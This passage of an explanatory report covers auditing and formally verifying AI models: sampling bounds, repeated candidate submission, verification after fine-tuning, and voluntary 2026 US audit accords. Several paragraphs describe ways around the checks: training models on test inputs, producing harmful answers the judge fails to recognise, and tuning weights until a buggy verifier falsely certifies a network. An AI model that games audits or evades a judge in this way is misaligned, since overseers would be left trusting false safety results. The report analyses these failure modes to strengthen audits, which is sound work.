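If a developer can submit another model after each rejection, the auditor again has to deal with a class of models, which auditing a single model was supposed to avoid. Suppose 20 candidates are all unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 are rejected is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

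The 5% comes from the sampling bound. A model whose failure rate is exactly 3/n has a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure, so the developer in this example can eventually get a slightly too dangerous model through the audit by testing enough candidates.

Correcting for independent repetition takes only about twice as many trials per candidate. To keep the overall chance of a wrong approval at 5%, each of the 20 candidates should have at most a 0.25% chance of passing, which requires pn to be about 6 instead of 3. The auditor has to know how many candidates there will be, including any that the developer tested privately on the same inputs and dropped.

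Optimising the models against the audit can do more damage. If the developer sees the test inputs and trains on them, later candidates may pass almost every time without being any safer on other inputs. Using fresh random inputs for each candidate prevents this, but the developer could still train a model to produce harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise, which lowers d.

The share of approved models that are unsafe also depends on what the developer submits. If the developer submits 20 safe models that always pass and 20 unsafe ones that pass 5% of the time, about one approved model in 21 is unsafe. If the developer's method produces only unsafe models, every approved model is unsafe, no matter how strict the audit is.

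A sound verifier doesn't have this problem, since it never certifies an unsafe candidate, no matter how many it checks. But real verifiers have bugs, and a developer who keeps adjusting the weights until a verifier returns "holds" may end up with a network that passes only because of a bug. Murray's altered networks show that weights can be set so that an overlooked detail, such as rounding, leads to a false certificate.

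### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, changes the weights, so strictly speaking the old proof is about a different network. Whether its conclusion still holds depends on how much slack it had. The three-ReLU network used earlier to explain bound propagation makes this concrete:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1 and the property that y stays below 0.6. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the three output weights, which are 1, −1 and −1, by at most δ. The first unit never exceeds 2 and the others never exceed 1, so y changes by at most 2δ + δ + δ = 4δ. The proof with two cases showed that y is at most 0, so the property survives any δ below 0.15. The proof with four cases showed only that y is at most ½, which leaves room for a δ below 0.025. Both proofs establish the same property of the original network,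 but the tighter one tolerates updates six times as large.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) verifies a network whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers, so the result still holds after any update that keeps the weights inside those intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but give looser bounds on the network's outputs, so the proof may fail.

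An auditor without the new weights still needs evidence that an update was small. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only in a permitted way, without revealing the weights. The permitted change can have a limited total size, affect a limited number of weights, or have a low rank, meaning roughly that it combines only a few independent patterns. Only the limit on size fits the argument about slack, because changing a single weight by a large amount satisfies the other two limits and could still break the property.

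When an update is too large for the slack, the verifier has to run again, but it can reuse part of the first proof. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) keeps the tree of splits from the first proof and uses it to guide the second. In the paper's example, which has four ReLUs, the original proof computes limits for nine cases and has to split four of them. For the updated network, starting from the five cases that weren't split reduces the number of computations from nine to five. Dropping splits that helped little the first time reduces it to three.

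This reuse is safe because the verifier recomputes every limit with the new weights. An unhelpful old tree wastes time but can't produce a wrong "holds" verdict. Ugare and colleagues calculate how small an update must be for the old tree to fit the new network exactly, and find that the trees often remain similar after larger updates. On average, their tool was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

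Some of the work also carries over when the network stays the same but the question changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of active and inactive units that an earlier run ruled out. For example, if a combination is impossible for every input in a region, it is also impossible in any smaller region inside it.

Another technique stores a box of values for the units in a middle layer, along with a proof that every point in the box leads to an acceptable output. A new query needs no further work if its values at that layer fit inside the box. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the benefit varies widely with the network, the property and the training method. With a box at layer two of a seven-layer network, each match saves five sevenths of the work. If preparing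 and checking the boxes takes a tenth of the original running time, the method saves time only if more than 14% of queries match. Below that it slows verification, which the researchers also observed in practice. Their tool predicts whether boxes will help and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier technique.

A sampling result can also remain useful after the model is updated. If the old and new models give different answers on a share q of inputs, the failure rate rises by at most q. Estimating q takes as many runs as a new test, but nobody has to judge whether the answers are harmful. This works well for classifiers but is less useful for a language model, whose wording may change in almost every answer.

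### Guarantees that cover every version

These methods reduce the computation needed for repeated verification, but each update still has to be verified. A developer who releases an update every month and cuts the work of verifying each one by a factor of 2.4 still does the equivalent of five full verifications a year. If a guarantee comes from the architecture, one proof covers all the updates. The extra ReLU that caps an output at 2.5 provides such a guarantee, as long as fine-tuning doesn't change it.

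A training method gives weaker assurance. Training a network to have a small L, or few undecided units, makes a proof likely to succeed, but someone still has to check the finished weights. That check can be quick. Murray took between 5 and 192 seconds per network to compute the quantities behind L, then milliseconds per input. Murray cites recent work that applies this kind of certification to models with a billion weights, far more than any network in the verification competitions.

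Building a guarantee into a network's design is more useful than auditing single models when a developer updates its model often or chooses among many candidates for release, or when customers fine-tune their own copies. This approach works only for properties that a designer can express as a constraint on the network. Auditing a single model is better when the model rarely changes, or when it happens to have a property that no known design enforces without a large loss of accuracy.

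### What current audits require

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Developers should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

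The accord gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date they will form internal safety teams and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

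Neither the four layers nor the list of deadlines mentions access to weights, inference code or training records, so access will presumably depend on each contract. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, but the question is fair because the developers are hiring the auditors themselves.

The US government also has a voluntary testing framework, which lets companies submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). At a thousand trials a second, 30 days allow 2.6 billion trials, slightly too few for a limit of one in a billion.

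Under the accord, the external auditor evaluates the developer's controls, which is different from testing whether a model has a given property. Some findings about controls can still be quantitative. If an auditor plants 300 randomly chosen test attacks and the developer's monitoring catches all of them, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of attacks of that kind that the monitoring misses.

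An auditor who can only send prompts to a frontier model can claim "estimated for a distribution" about its behaviour if the prompts are a random sample from a stated source and the judge's error rate is known. Otherwise the auditor can claim only "no failure found". Access to the weights makes the search for failures more effective, but nobody can yet prove for every input that a frontier model's answers are harmless. Even unlimited analysis of the weights may not reveal something the developer has hidden. "Proved for every input" is realistic today for small components, simple limits that a filter enforces, and some properties of the surrounding software, such as not crashing.

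A careful auditor of a large model might therefore sign this statement: "We tested the files with these hashes, at this precision, with these instructions and no tools, on a million requests drawn at random from last month's traffic. Our judge, who catches 90% of harmful answers, found none. The developer was allowed four candidates, each tested on fresh requests. With 95% confidence, at most five requests in a million from the same source would get a harmful answer." The limit would be three per million if the judge caught every harmful answer and the developer were allowed only one candidate.
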